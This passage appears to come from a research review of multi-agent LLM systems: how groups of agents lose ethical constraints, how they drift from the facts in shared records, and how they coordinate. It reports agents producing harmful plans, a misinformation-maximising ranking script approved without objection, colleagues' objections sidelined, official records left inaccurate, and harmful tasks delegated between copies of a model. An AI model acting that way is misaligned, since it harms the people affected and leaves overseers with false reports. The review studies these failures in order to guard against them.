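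Across the ten consulting jobs, groups' ethics scores were 2.92 points lower than single agents' on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals score close to 7. After Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, a gap of 2.27 points remained. The gap also appeared within individual jobs, such as one about painkiller sales, where single agents that wrote a real proposal averaged 5.16 and groups averaged 3.42. The gap was much smaller in the programming tasks, at about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 in consulting.

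Model graders might reward cautious language rather than ethical plans, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the consulting proposals without knowing whether a group or a single agent had written each one. They asked the raters to judge what would happen if a company followed the proposal and to give no credit for careful wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the groups 0.38 and the single agents 0.72, while the model graders had given the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85. The raters were crowdworkers with no special knowledge of ethics, and only one person rated each proposal, so the researchers could not measure agreement between raters.

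#### Other explanations for the gap

The scores alone don't show that the groups forgot a constraint. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which business and ethics conflict, so a group that does more of what the client asked will tend to score lower on ethics. Some of the sepsis results fit this explanation. In runs with the later model Claude Opus 4.5, most single agents wrote a plain prompt that defaulted to treating every patient, which misses almost no cases but costs a lot. The groups tried more approaches and found cheaper policies that missed more patients. The single agents may have scored well on ethics partly because they put less effort into cutting costs.

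In the consulting jobs, the client never asks for an ethical plan. That constraint comes from the model's training, so the groups failed at their shared objective only if it includes the standards that Anthropic trained into each member. A designer who wants to include those standards can't rely on the client to mention them. In the programming tasks, the written specification did include the ethical goal.

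The gap also depends on the model. It was generally smaller with Opus 4.5, and Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in groups. With GPT-5-mini, single agents often did better than groups on business, partly because group members failed to send emails in the right format. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that when one copy of a model could delegate harmful tasks to another, the share of tasks carried out in full rose from 30.6% to 77.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 but fell from 20.4% to 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

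### Where the constraint went

The transcripts are better evidence than the scores that groups lose constraints. Shen and colleagues found that this happened mainly when agents with narrow jobs didn't consider the constraint, or when agents that did consider it failed to change the result.

Agents responsible for financial projections or web searches usually just did those jobs, while agents that could see the whole problem were more likely to raise concerns. In the programming tasks, the project manager's tickets didn't always include the limits that applied to the whole program. In one run, the agent assigned to write the evaluation script for the news recommender received no instructions about misinformation and came up with a strategy that maximised it.

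One pair of runs on the news task shows in detail how this can end. The specification asked for less than 5% misinformation among the 50 recommended articles, which allows two false articles. The single agent's notes repeated the 5% limit. Its code multiplied each article's expected popularity by (1 − 0.7 × risk of misinformation), so that a risky article moved down the list. The group's notes also named low misinformation as a goal, but gave the target as 20%. Its ranking code gave each article the score

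0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

and put the highest scores first. False articles therefore went to the top. The final list contained 44 of them, compared with 10 for the single agent, and attracted 4.1 million views against 2.7 million.

Both programs broke the limit, so keeping the constraint in view did not guarantee meeting it. But the group's formula looks more like a mistake than a decision to trade accuracy for views. In the code, the result is called a "priority score", which would make sense for deciding which articles fact-checkers should look at first. The agent that wrote it may have been solving that problem instead of the one in the specification. Shen and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the fact that one agent wrote the notes and another wrote the ranking code, and neither saw the other's work.

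In the programming groups, each coding agent needed another agent's approval before its work counted as finished. The agent with the misinformation-maximising script sent it to the agent in charge of ranking, which had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the script without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and did not compare the new code with their own.

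In the consulting groups, agents often noticed ethical problems, but their colleagues could ignore their concerns. When some agents refused to take part, the rest stopped emailing them and carried on, so the communication director was less likely to hear the objections. Other agents stayed involved and, trying to help their colleagues, added warnings and compliance measures to a harmful plan that a single agent would have replaced. The bank proposal, for instance, still targeted low-income areas but gained a section on documenting the business reasons for doing so in case regulators asked.

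### A company record that lost the cause

A constraint can also disappear when agents pass on summaries. The Strange Loop Canon blog post *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated company, Helios Field Services, in which five agents run operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and compliance. When a key customer, a medical firm, has an outage, the agents have to deal with it and keep the official records accurate, using tickets, email, chat and a billing system.

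Part of the cause was a decision to hold back an approval. The finance agent wrote about "release timing" and left out the decision. The engineering agent read that and wrote about the sequence of releases, without mentioning a hold. The operations agent read engineering's version and changed the work order to "monitoring", with a note about a handover. Each summary was reasonable from one department's point of view, but by the sixth round the company's record no longer contained the cause.

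The billing system ended up wrong too. The agents left its clock for measuring the customer's time without service stopped, even though the outage had lasted long enough for the company to owe a review and a credit. Decisive evidence had reached all five agents in the fifth round, but they wrote five more reports without correcting the record. A single agent that went through the same scenario with the same random seeds did not drift from the facts.

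The post doesn't give the number of runs or name the models, and its author tried several scenarios before finding one that produced the effect. It is evidence that the failure can happen, with no indication of how often. The scenarios that didn't produce it may be more useful to a designer:

- When every role could see the same lasting document, the agents behaved like a group editing one note.
- When the raw evidence was visible early, the agents had less room to settle on a wrong account.
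- When prompts told agents to read carefully and revise stale explanations, or described their goals in terms of integrity, the agents stayed closer to the truth.
- When the scenario was obviously about whether to lie or play down a serious problem, the agents were cautious.

A designer could do the first three deliberately. Strange Loop Canon reports them as obstacles to building the test and gives no scores. Several may also have changed at once, so it isn't clear which would work alone. The timing of the evidence seems to matter, since the agents in the final version had access to the truth but ignored it once they had each written an account.

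### Ways to keep the constraint

A designer dividing a task can repeat the constraint in every sub-task, make one agent responsible for the whole, or check the assembled result. None has been tested well enough to make the others unnecessary, and the best choice depends partly on the constraint.

#### Repeat it in every sub-task

Repeating a constraint takes little effort, and agents can't reliably guess one they weren't given. Wu and Gong simulated a company in which each agent knew only its own department's rules. In one of their examples, a research agent records that it has fixed a bug in "Titan", a secret project. A marketing agent that doesn't know the project is secret then announces the fix in an email to customers. Across 160 cases in which the requested action would break a rule, Claude Opus 4.6 broke it 14% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 98% of the time. The other six models fell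 in between.

Those figures show how agents behave without the rule. The best evidence that adding the missing part helps comes from Mediratta and colleagues, whose pairs of agents did much better once each agent saw both requests. But the missing part in that study was a second feature to build, which an agent may take more seriously than a limit on how to build the first.

Instructions can also change as agents pass them on. In an example from Li, Ma and colleagues' *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026), a summary turns an order not to delete anything outside one folder into an order to "clean up irrelevant files". The news group's change from 5% to 20% may be a real case of this. Li and colleagues propose keeping each constraint in a separate record that every sub-task inherits, and having a program check the record before any important action, so that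 the agents don't need to remember the rule.

Wu and Gong built a system of this kind, in which each piece of information keeps its label even when an agent rewrites it. Before the marketing agent can send its email, a program queries the research department's system, which returns only a yes or no on whether information about Titan may leave the company. The system caught 96% of violations, compared with 74% for a model that judged each action without knowing the other departments' rules. However, the reported accuracy implies that it also blocked about 11 of the 40 legitimate actions in the test. Wu and Gong wrote the test cases themselves, and the system can only enforce rules written in a form a program can check.

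#### Give one agent the whole

The single agents in both the consulting and the Helios experiments kept to the constraint better than the groups did. A single agent is therefore a reasonable default when a constraint matters a great deal and one agent can manage the work. The designer gives up the benefits of a group, such as speed or the higher business scores that Shen and colleagues found.

A compromise is to keep the group but put one agent in charge of the constraint. Strange Loop Canon suggests, speculatively, having an agent maintain the company's official state. The agent in charge of the constraint needs access to the full goal and the authority to reject work. In the news task, the project manager received the whole specification, including the 5% limit, but its job was to hand out tickets. In the consulting groups, the communication director wrote the whole proposal, but its job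 was to combine what the others sent.

Agents can also share a view of the whole without a leader. In the privacy experiments of Patil and colleagues, an attacker questioned several agents and tried to infer a secret by combining their answers. When each agent judged its own questions with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, two of the models tested blocked only 31% and 39% of the sensitive ones. When the agents could see a joint record of all the questions and answers, and voted on each reply, they blocked 86% to 90%. They still let through 66% to 70% of the harmless combinations of questions, close to the 64% to 76% let through by agents judging alone. Agents that each tried to guess the attacker's aims by themselves blocked about as many sensitive questions as the voting agents, but let through only 53% to 62% of the harmless ones.

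The joint record probably helped, but the voting rule changed at the same time. A single vote could block a reply, so having several voters would raise the number of refusals even if the record didn't help them. An experiment with the same rule and no record would show how much each contributed.

#### Check the assembled result

The most direct way to protect a measurable constraint is to measure it on the finished product. One timing test would show that the customer-service program takes 2.4 seconds. Counting the false articles in a trial list drawn from labeled data would have exposed the news recommender's problem before anyone deployed it. The reviewers in that experiment missed the problem because they checked the parts against tests that did not cover it.

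Shen and colleagues also write, in a list of their contributions, that "naive review-based interventions" did not close the ethics gap. They describe no experiment and give no numbers to support this, and they later list monitor agents as a topic for future work. The weak approval step in the programming groups is therefore the only review whose failure they document.

The model graders' results give some reason to expect a better review to work. The graders saw each consulting proposal in full, had a list of ethical questions and had no stake in finishing the job. They scored the groups' proposals much lower than the single agents', broadly in line with the human raters. Models in that position can evidently recognise many of the problems that agents inside the group let through. A designer could send low-scoring proposals back for revision, but the group might add reassuring language to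 the same plan, as the consulting agents did when colleagues criticised their work.

A final check comes too late to enforce some constraints. Li and colleagues describe a coding assistant that delivers a clean patch after sending private code to an outside service. Nothing in the patch would reveal the leak. Rules about secrecy, deletion or spending need to be checked before each risky action, whereas a time limit can be checked at the end.

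Even when a check works, the group still has to decide which agents should change. In the customer-service example, all three agents learn from the failed timing test that the program is 0.4 seconds too slow. If each one switches to its quick version, the program meets the limit but loses 10 right answers per 100, when switching only the drafting agent would have met the limit with a loss of 3.

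## Making separate choices fit together

The three agents in the customer-service example all want the same program and all know that it is 0.4 seconds too slow, but they still need a way to decide which of them should make a change. If they use trial and error, they can end up with a combination of choices far from the best. If they are copies of one agent, they may all make the same change when only one of them should.

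### Stuck at 7 when 11 is possible

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the standard example, the climbing game. Agent A picks a row, agent B picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | B: first | B: second | B: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: first | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| A: second | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| A: third | 0 | 0 | 5 |

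The agents don't know these numbers at the start. They play many rounds, and each agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of the value of each of its actions a. After playing a and receiving a reward r, it moves the estimate a little towards r:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a))

Here λ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The agents choose actions almost at random at first, then increasingly choose those with the highest estimates.

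In the early rounds, each agent learns how well its actions do against a random partner. A's first action averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, while its second averages −5.7 and its third 1.7. For B, the averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. The third action looks best to both agents, so they both choose it and get a payoff of 5.

They then improve one step at a time. While B keeps to its third action, A switches to its second, which gives a payoff of 6. B then switches to its second action, which raises the payoff to 7. They stop there because if either agent tries its first action alone, the payoff falls to −30. If B is choosing between its first and second actions, A's first action is A's best choice only when B plays its first action more than 73% of the time.

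Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that it arises when the actions that lead to a worse outcome earn a higher average reward with an arbitrary partner than the actions that lead to the best outcome.

Seeing what other agents do doesn't necessarily help. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that could see each other's actions and kept a separate estimate for every combination. These agents could learn that 11 was available, but they did little better because they still chose actions by averaging over what the partner had been doing. Claus and Boutilier argue that both kinds of agent almost surely reach an equilibrium if they gradually explore less, but it need not be the best one. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar result for a common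 modern design, in which a central "critic" sees every agent's action during training and scores the combination. In the climbing game, this critic pushes each agent in the same direction, on average, as a critic that sees only that agent would.

Shi and Liu (2022), in *CURO*, found the same problem in both main families of multi-agent learning algorithms, so it isn't confined to old or simple methods. Language models may avoid it when they can read the payoffs in the rules of the game instead of having to discover them. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested a game in which Alice sees whether a lever would release a tiger or a trampoline, and decides whether to jump. Bob sees only whether she jumps, and decides whether to pull the lever. Never jumping and never pulling is an equilibrium, and earlier researchers found that two standard learning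 algorithms usually end up there. Several language models worked out the better plan from the description, in which Alice jumps only if there is a trampoline, so Bob can safely pull the lever when she does. But agents in a real codebase rarely get a description of every payoff, and may still have to learn from experience.

### Copies that have to differ

Suppose two copies of an agent must each pick one of two jobs without seeing the other's choice. If they have the same information, each picks the first job with the same probability p. They cover both jobs with probability

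p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is at most 1/2, when p is 1/2. No improvement to the model or the prompt can beat that limit as long as the copies keep choosing independently from the same probabilities. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove the general version. If N copies choose among K jobs, they all choose different ones with probability at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

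If 30 copies each pick one of 30 jobs evenly and independently at random, the probability that they cover every job is about one in 780 billion. A designer will usually care more about how many jobs get done. The probability that nobody picks a given job is (29/30)³⁰, or about 0.36. On average, the copies therefore cover about 64% of the jobs, or 19 of the 30, and the other 11 copies duplicate work.

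Random choice is still much better than a fixed rule such as "take the most important job", which sends all 30 copies to the same job. Trying again doesn't help if the copies all respond to the clash in the same way. *LoopBench* (2025) is a test in which agents arranged in a ring must choose different colours from their neighbours. It leaves out fixed greedy rules because they have this problem and provably fail on symmetric rings.

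#### What a shared strategy can guarantee

Designers often give every agent the same strategy, partly because it is much easier to train one strategy than thirty. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the agents are interchangeable and receive the same payoff, any locally optimal shared strategy is a Nash equilibrium. A shared strategy is locally optimal if no small change made by all the agents at once would improve it. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise the payoff by changing its own behaviour alone, even with a large change.

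The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one agent could raise the expected payoff by g > 0 if it alone switched to some action a. Now let all n agents move a small amount of probability ε onto a. The probability that this changes exactly one agent's action is about nε, while the probability that it changes two or more is of order ε². The expected payoff therefore changes by

nεg + terms of order ε²

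When ε is small enough, the first term outweighs the rest, so the small shared change raises the payoff. The strategy therefore wasn't a local optimum.

The result means that one agent can't improve the group's outcome by changing alone, but several agents changing together might. For example, the two coin-tossing taxis would go from an average of 1.5 to 2 if one always went home and the other always went to work. The coin-tossing strategy is also fragile, because if one taxi becomes slightly more likely to go home, the other does best by always going to work.

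Emmons and colleagues show that, apart from some special cases, a shared optimum remains stable under small changes by several agents only if it involves no randomness. In random games with two to five players, the best shared strategy they found involved randomness in 36% to 60% of games, depending on game size. In those games, the agents could have done better by behaving differently from one another.

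Sometimes copies should all choose the same action. In another of their examples, ten robots get a reward of 1 if they all choose action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and 0 otherwise. Identical robots that randomise between b and c would get the higher reward at most 39% of the time, so they should all choose a.

Agents that share a strategy can still behave differently if they observe different things. For example, thirty copies of an agent that follow the rule "take the job that matches your number" will cover all 30 jobs if someone has given each copy a different number.

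### What copies of language models do

The limit of 1/2 helps to interpret the results of Sinishaw and colleagues, who ran about 53,000 games with copies of 13 models. The small open-weight models were much better at matching than at differing. Size made no consistent difference among them, and Gemma 3 12B, one of the larger ones, was among the worst at differing. When the small models played in teams, adding a third action lowered nearly all their scores to the equilibrium score or below.

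GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two stronger models, scored at least 0.86 out of 1 in the two-player games that required copies to differ. Copies that choose with the same probabilities can't get far above 0 on this scale, so these copies must have used some difference between them. That difference was probably in the prompt, since the researchers queried one copy as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. A capable model can turn those labels into a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option". If so, the small models had the same labels but failed to use them.

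Anthropic found that copies also make similar choices when they have almost unlimited options. In one experiment, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a shared codebase) called "mvp-game-loop". If each copy has a 60% chance of picking a particular name, any two copies will clash at least 36% of the time, however many other names are available.

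Duplicated projects waste more effort than duplicate branch names, which are easy to fix. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half decided to build either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could communicate, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic expects less conformity outside its experiments, where agents will have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

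#### A role needs a rule

The obvious remedy is to give each copy a different role. Yuan and colleagues tested this with pairs of agents running on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, labelling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower". Each pair had ten steps to collect eight targets without communicating. Some targets required exactly one agent to choose them, and others required both at once.

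With all randomness in the model's output turned off, pairs of agents never finished the tasks that required them to split up, even with labels such as "Leader". The labels didn't assign targets, so both agents picked the most obvious one, collided, and revised their choices in the same way. More randomness led them to choose different targets on some steps but also made them worse at choosing the same target when they needed to.

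The table shows how often pairs finished under three sets of instructions, with the labels present and some randomness in every case.

| Instructions | Agents must split up | Agents must meet | Some targets of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Predict the partner's choice and respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Work out a division for the whole team, then take your own part | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

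Predicting the partner's choice helped less than one might expect. When the agents had to split up, their predictions were right only about 30% of the time. For example, if each agent predicts that its partner will take the red ball, both go for the blue one, and both predictions are wrong.

Under the third set of instructions, each agent works out whether a target needs one agent or two, puts the targets in order, and uses its label to find its own assignment. Copies tend to arrive at the same order, so their similarity becomes useful. Without the step of working out what each target needs, success on the mixed tasks fell from 99.3% to 18%. Yuan and colleagues designed both the method and the test, so the method may do less well on other tasks, particularly those in which agents see different parts of the scene.

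In Anthropic's game-building experiment, the results changed little when prompts listed which kinds of teams to form or made one agent the chief executive. The list has the same gap as the label "Leader" because it doesn't specify which agent should join which team. The chief executive could have assigned agents to teams, so something else must also have gone wrong, and Anthropic mentions the models' poor taste in games.

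### Conventions that fail across models

Agents can avoid many clashes by following a convention, a rule that everyone expects everyone else to follow. In the customer-service example, the rule could be that whichever agent can save the missing 0.4 seconds while losing the fewest right answers should switch. Under this rule, the drafting agent switches once the agents have shared their figures. But agents from different developers may each follow a sensible convention that the others don't share.

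Hayler and colleagues study this with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees whether a cat or a dog is on her side of a wall. She can switch on a light that Bob sees, leave it off, remove the wall for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can then guess the animal or stop for a reward of 0.5. If he guesses, they receive 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong.

If both players take "light on" to mean "cat", they get 10 every time, and the opposite convention works just as well. Without a convention, the best plan is to remove the wall and get 10 − 5 = 5. Assuming Bob guesses, using the light is better than removing the wall only if Alice is more than 75% sure that he will read it as she does.

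Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean "cat" and did well when paired with itself. In one game with GPT-5.2 as Bob, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, but it used the light anyway. GPT-5.2 took "dog" to be the natural meaning.

Hayler and colleagues also had five models write programs that could play either role, then paired the programs in different ways. The table shows the average scores, with and without an extra instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions.

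| Pairing | Usual instructions | Told to avoid arbitrary conventions |
|---|---|---|
| A program with itself | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| Two programs that one model wrote in separate runs | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| Programs by different models | −0.51 | 4.46 |

A designer who tested each program only with itself would have seen an almost perfect score. The programs often used alphabetical order to choose a convention, but they applied it differently. Some put "cat" before "dog" but wrongly put "on" before "off", so they matched "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, and matched "cat" with "off". Even a correctly applied alphabetical rule could fail between languages, because in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

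Telling the models that they were playing with a copy didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.2 had been removing the wall about 75% of the time, but this fell to about 5% after it learned that its partner was identical. The rest of the time it switched on the light, whichever animal it saw. It acted as if a copy would know what the light meant, even though the light carried no information.

More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 with low reasoning effort to 0.86 with high effort, because it more often assumed a convention that its partner didn't share. Of two newer models, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it 74% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time even with high effort.

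#### The cost of playing safe

An agent instructed to avoid arbitrary conventions is supposed to check whether it is relying on a signal or role assignment that could just as well be reversed. When Hayler and colleagues gave this instruction to four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, every pairing got exactly 5 in every game.

The same instruction does harm when agents have time to develop a convention. In a ten-round version of the game, Alice can reveal the answer in the early rounds to teach Bob what her signals mean. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of 100 this way. With the instruction, they took the safe option in every round and scored 50. In another game, two agents had to cross a bridge that would collapse if they were both on it for too long. The instruction prevented collapses, but the failure rate for Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 14% to 30% because each agent waited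 for the other to go first.

A designer who controls every agent can write an arbitrary convention, such as "light on means cat", into all the prompts. This works better than having the agents avoid arbitrary conventions. Avoiding them makes more sense when the agents will work with unfamiliar partners.

Agents without an agreed convention may still meet at an option that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. This works only if the same option stands out to all of them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the choices of more than 20 models with those of people, because a difference could cause failures in mixed teams. An option can also stand out without having the highest payoff. Hayler and colleagues gave two programs a choice that included a lever worth 1.01 and a less valuable lever marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that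 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. A designer therefore can't assume that a mixed group of models will all choose the highest payoff when another option is more conspicuous, even though nearly everyone picks the high option in the Hi-Lo game.

### Shared random numbers and task claims

If two agents can see the same random number, they can use it to choose between equally good ways of matching their choices. The number alone can't make identical agents choose differently, because they all respond to it in the same way, so they also need something that distinguishes them. Suppose 30 agents are numbered 1 to 30 and have the same list of 30 jobs. Each agent can use the shared random number to shuffle the list and then take the job at its own position. Together they cover all 30 jobs without sending messages, and no agent is always stuck with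 the same kind of job. But an agent whose list contains an extra job will probably shuffle it into a different order and take another agent's job.

Task claims work better when the list of jobs keeps changing. An agent claims a job before starting it, and the others then choose something else. The claim has to be atomic, meaning that checking whether a job is free and taking it happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise two agents can see that the same job is free and both claim it.

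Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a simple way to keep agents from working on the same task. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file named after it to the shared codebase. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system rejected the second claim, and that agent had to pick another. Without an orchestrator, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

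Claiming jobs helps only if there are separate jobs to claim. When the agents first tried to compile the kernel, they treated it as one huge task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this by compiling a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with an established one. Different agents then ran into different bugs and could fix them in parallel.

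Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had less success. Its agents coordinated through one shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Some agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and Cursor found that more prompting didn't help. Even when the locks worked, 20 agents got through only about as much work as two or three, because most of them were waiting. Carlini's agents had a separate file for each task, so an agent claiming one task didn't block an agent claiming another. That may explain much of the difference, although the two projects differed in other ways. If a program handed out tasks and took them back after a time limit, agents wouldn't have to remember to release locks.

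### Training agents to be optimistic or cautious

Roles and claims help agents divide work, but they don't get learning agents from 7 to 11 in the climbing game. One remedy is to make the agents optimistic, so that each judges an action by the best result it can produce, assuming its partner will choose the matching action. In the climbing game, the best results for A's three actions are 11, 7 and 5, and for B's they are 11, 7 and 6, so both agents choose their first action and get 11.

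*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) applies the idea to a modern learning algorithm. Its optimistic agents scored 275 in a repeated climbing game, equivalent to 25 rounds at 11 points each. The other three methods tested scored 175, 175 and 150, equivalent to 25 rounds at 7, 7 and 6.

Optimism fails when there are several best combinations. Claus and Boutilier show this with a game in which two agents get 10 if they both choose their first action or both choose their third, but −10 if one chooses the first and the other the third. If both choose the second, they get 2, and every other combination gives them 0. Optimistic agents avoid the second action but can't tell which of the other two their partner will choose, and they did badly in experiments. Other agents weighted each action's best result by the estimated probability that their partner would match it. They reached 10 every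 time, although Claus and Boutilier call these experiments preliminary.

Luck can also mislead an optimistic agent. If an action usually yields nothing but occasionally yields 20 by chance, an agent that remembers only the best result will prefer it to an action that reliably yields 11. Shi and Liu's approach doesn't depend on optimism. They train the agents on easier versions of the task, with a modified reward function, and then transfer what the agents learn to the original task.

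Training with varied partners discourages private conventions. If half of an agent's training partners read "light on" as "cat" and the other half as "dog", the agent learns that the light is useless and removes the wall. Hayler and colleagues did something similar without retraining any models, by automatically searching for a prompt instruction that raised the scores of programs from separate runs of Grok 4.1 Fast. The resulting instruction was to "prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". It also brought modest gains when different models played together.

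In the climbing game, optimism and varied partners have opposite effects. Partners who choose unpredictably make the third action look best, which is how the agents got stuck originally. A designer therefore needs to know whether the agents will always work with the partners they trained with. If so, optimistic training can raise their payoff to 11. But if the designer later replaces one agent with another that has learned to play its second action, the remaining agent will keep playing its first, and the pair will get −30.

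## Rewarding each agent for what it adds to the group's result

In the climbing game, both agents learn from the group's payoff. With two agents, each can still detect its own action's effect on that payoff. This is harder in a group of thirty, because most of the variation comes from the other twenty-nine agents.

Suppose thirty agents each answer one customer, and the group's score is the number of good answers. One agent is comparing two ways of writing answers, one that always works and one that never does. The other agents each succeed half the time, at random. If the agent's reward is the group's score, the better method raises its reward by 1 point, but the other agents' total has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The agent would have to try each method about 58 times before the 1-point difference reached two standard errors. With 300 agents, it would need about 600 tries of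 each.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent's action contributed to the result. One solution is to reward each agent for its own part of the work. This works for the thirty agents, because one customer's answer doesn't affect another's, but it fails when the parts interact, as they do in the customer-service program with its shared time limit.

Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, name two properties a designer wants in a reward. A reward is "factored" if a change in an agent's action raises the agent's reward exactly when it raises the group's score. A reward has high "learnability" if it depends a lot on the agent's own action and little on everyone else's. The group's score is factored but hard to learn from, while a local score is easy to learn from but often isn't factored. *Collectives for the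 Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that, in general, no set of rewards can be both factored and perfectly learnable for every agent, but a designer can find rewards that come much closer to this than the group's score or a local score does.

### The difference reward

Write z for all the agents' actions, z₋ᵢ for everyone's except agent i's, and G(z) for the group's score. Agent i's difference reward is

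Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

where cᵢ is a fixed default action, such as doing nothing. Wolpert and Tumer called it the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* compares it to the change in the group's score if the agent had never existed.

To see why this reward is factored, suppose agent i switches from action a to action b while the others carry on as before. Its reward changes by

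[G(z₋ᵢ, b) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)] − [G(z₋ᵢ, a) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)] = G(z₋ᵢ, b) − G(z₋ᵢ, a)

The default term is the same before and after the switch, so the agent's reward changes by exactly as much as the group's score. The same is true if the designer subtracts anything else that agent i can't affect. Subtracting the default term also removes much of the variation that the other agents cause in agent i's reward. For the thirty agents answering customers, it removes all of that variation, so Dᵢ is 1 if agent i's own answer is good and 0 otherwise.

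In a less straightforward case, three agents can each work on one of three jobs, and G is the number of jobs with at least one agent. If agents A and B are on job 1 and C is on job 2, G is 2.

| Agent | Job | G without this agent | Difference reward | Difference reward if A moves to job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rewarding each agent for being busy, or giving each the group's score, would give all three the same reward. The difference reward is 0 for the two duplicates. When A moves to job 3, its reward rises from 0 to 1, just as G rises from 2 to 3. But B's reward also rises to 1, although B didn't switch jobs, because B is now the only agent on job 1. So each agent's reward still includes some noise from the other agents. The rewards also don't determine which duplicate should move. If A and B both switch to job 3, they are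 duplicates again and nobody is on job 1, so they still need a role or a task claim to tell them apart.

Wolpert and colleagues tested the idea on packing problems. Twenty agents each chose a bin for one item, and the aim was to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with difference rewards used 3.3 bins on average, while agents that all received the group's score used 7.8. A standard search method without learning agents used 6.0. With difference rewards, 72% of runs ended within one bin of the best result, compared with none of the runs that used the group's score.

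The choice of default doesn't affect the proof, but it can affect how fast agents learn. In another test, agents chose music formats, and each one's satisfaction depended partly on what its neighbours chose. Subtracting the score the group would get if the agent chose all the formats worked much better than subtracting the score if it chose none.

### The same equilibria remain

When an agent changes its own action, its reward changes by the same amount as G, so it gains only if the group gains too. The game with difference rewards therefore has the same equilibria as the original common-payoff game, including the bad ones.

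Suppose both agents in the file-format game choose the old format, for a payoff of 6. The program needs both halves to work, so each agent's difference reward is 6 − 0 = 6. If one agent switches alone, its reward falls to 0. Agents stuck at 7 in the climbing game would stay there for the same reason. Difference rewards help agents find improvements that one of them can make alone, but when several must change together, the designer still needs something like an announcement or optimistic training.

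### When helping costs the helper

Groves's observation that a team has no incentive problem assumes that its members bear no private costs. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) introduces a game in which they do, based on Holmström's economic theory of moral hazard in teams. In that theory, effort is costly and hidden, and each member gets only a share of what the effort produces.

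Each of two agents has to choose among several options, one of which is unsafe. Only its partner can find out which one, by making a query. The query reduces the partner's payoff by 0.10 and means giving up a local question worth 0.35. The partner can then post a warning. An agent gets 0.15 for choosing the best safe option in its own case, and both agents get another 0.50 if both choose correctly. The table shows one agent's payoff if warnings are accurate and the agents follow them.

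| | Partner queries | Partner stays local |
|---|---|---|
| Agent queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent stays local | 0.50 | 0.35 |

"Both query" and "both local" are equilibria, and both agents prefer the first. But if the partner queries with probability p, querying is worth 0.55p − 0.10(1 − p) and staying local is worth 0.50p + 0.35(1 − p), so querying is better only when p is above 0.9. In the file-format game, the corresponding threshold was only 3/8.

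Raising the cost of a query makes this worse. At costs between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents would still earn more if both queried, but each would do better by leaving the querying to the other, so both querying is no longer an equilibrium.

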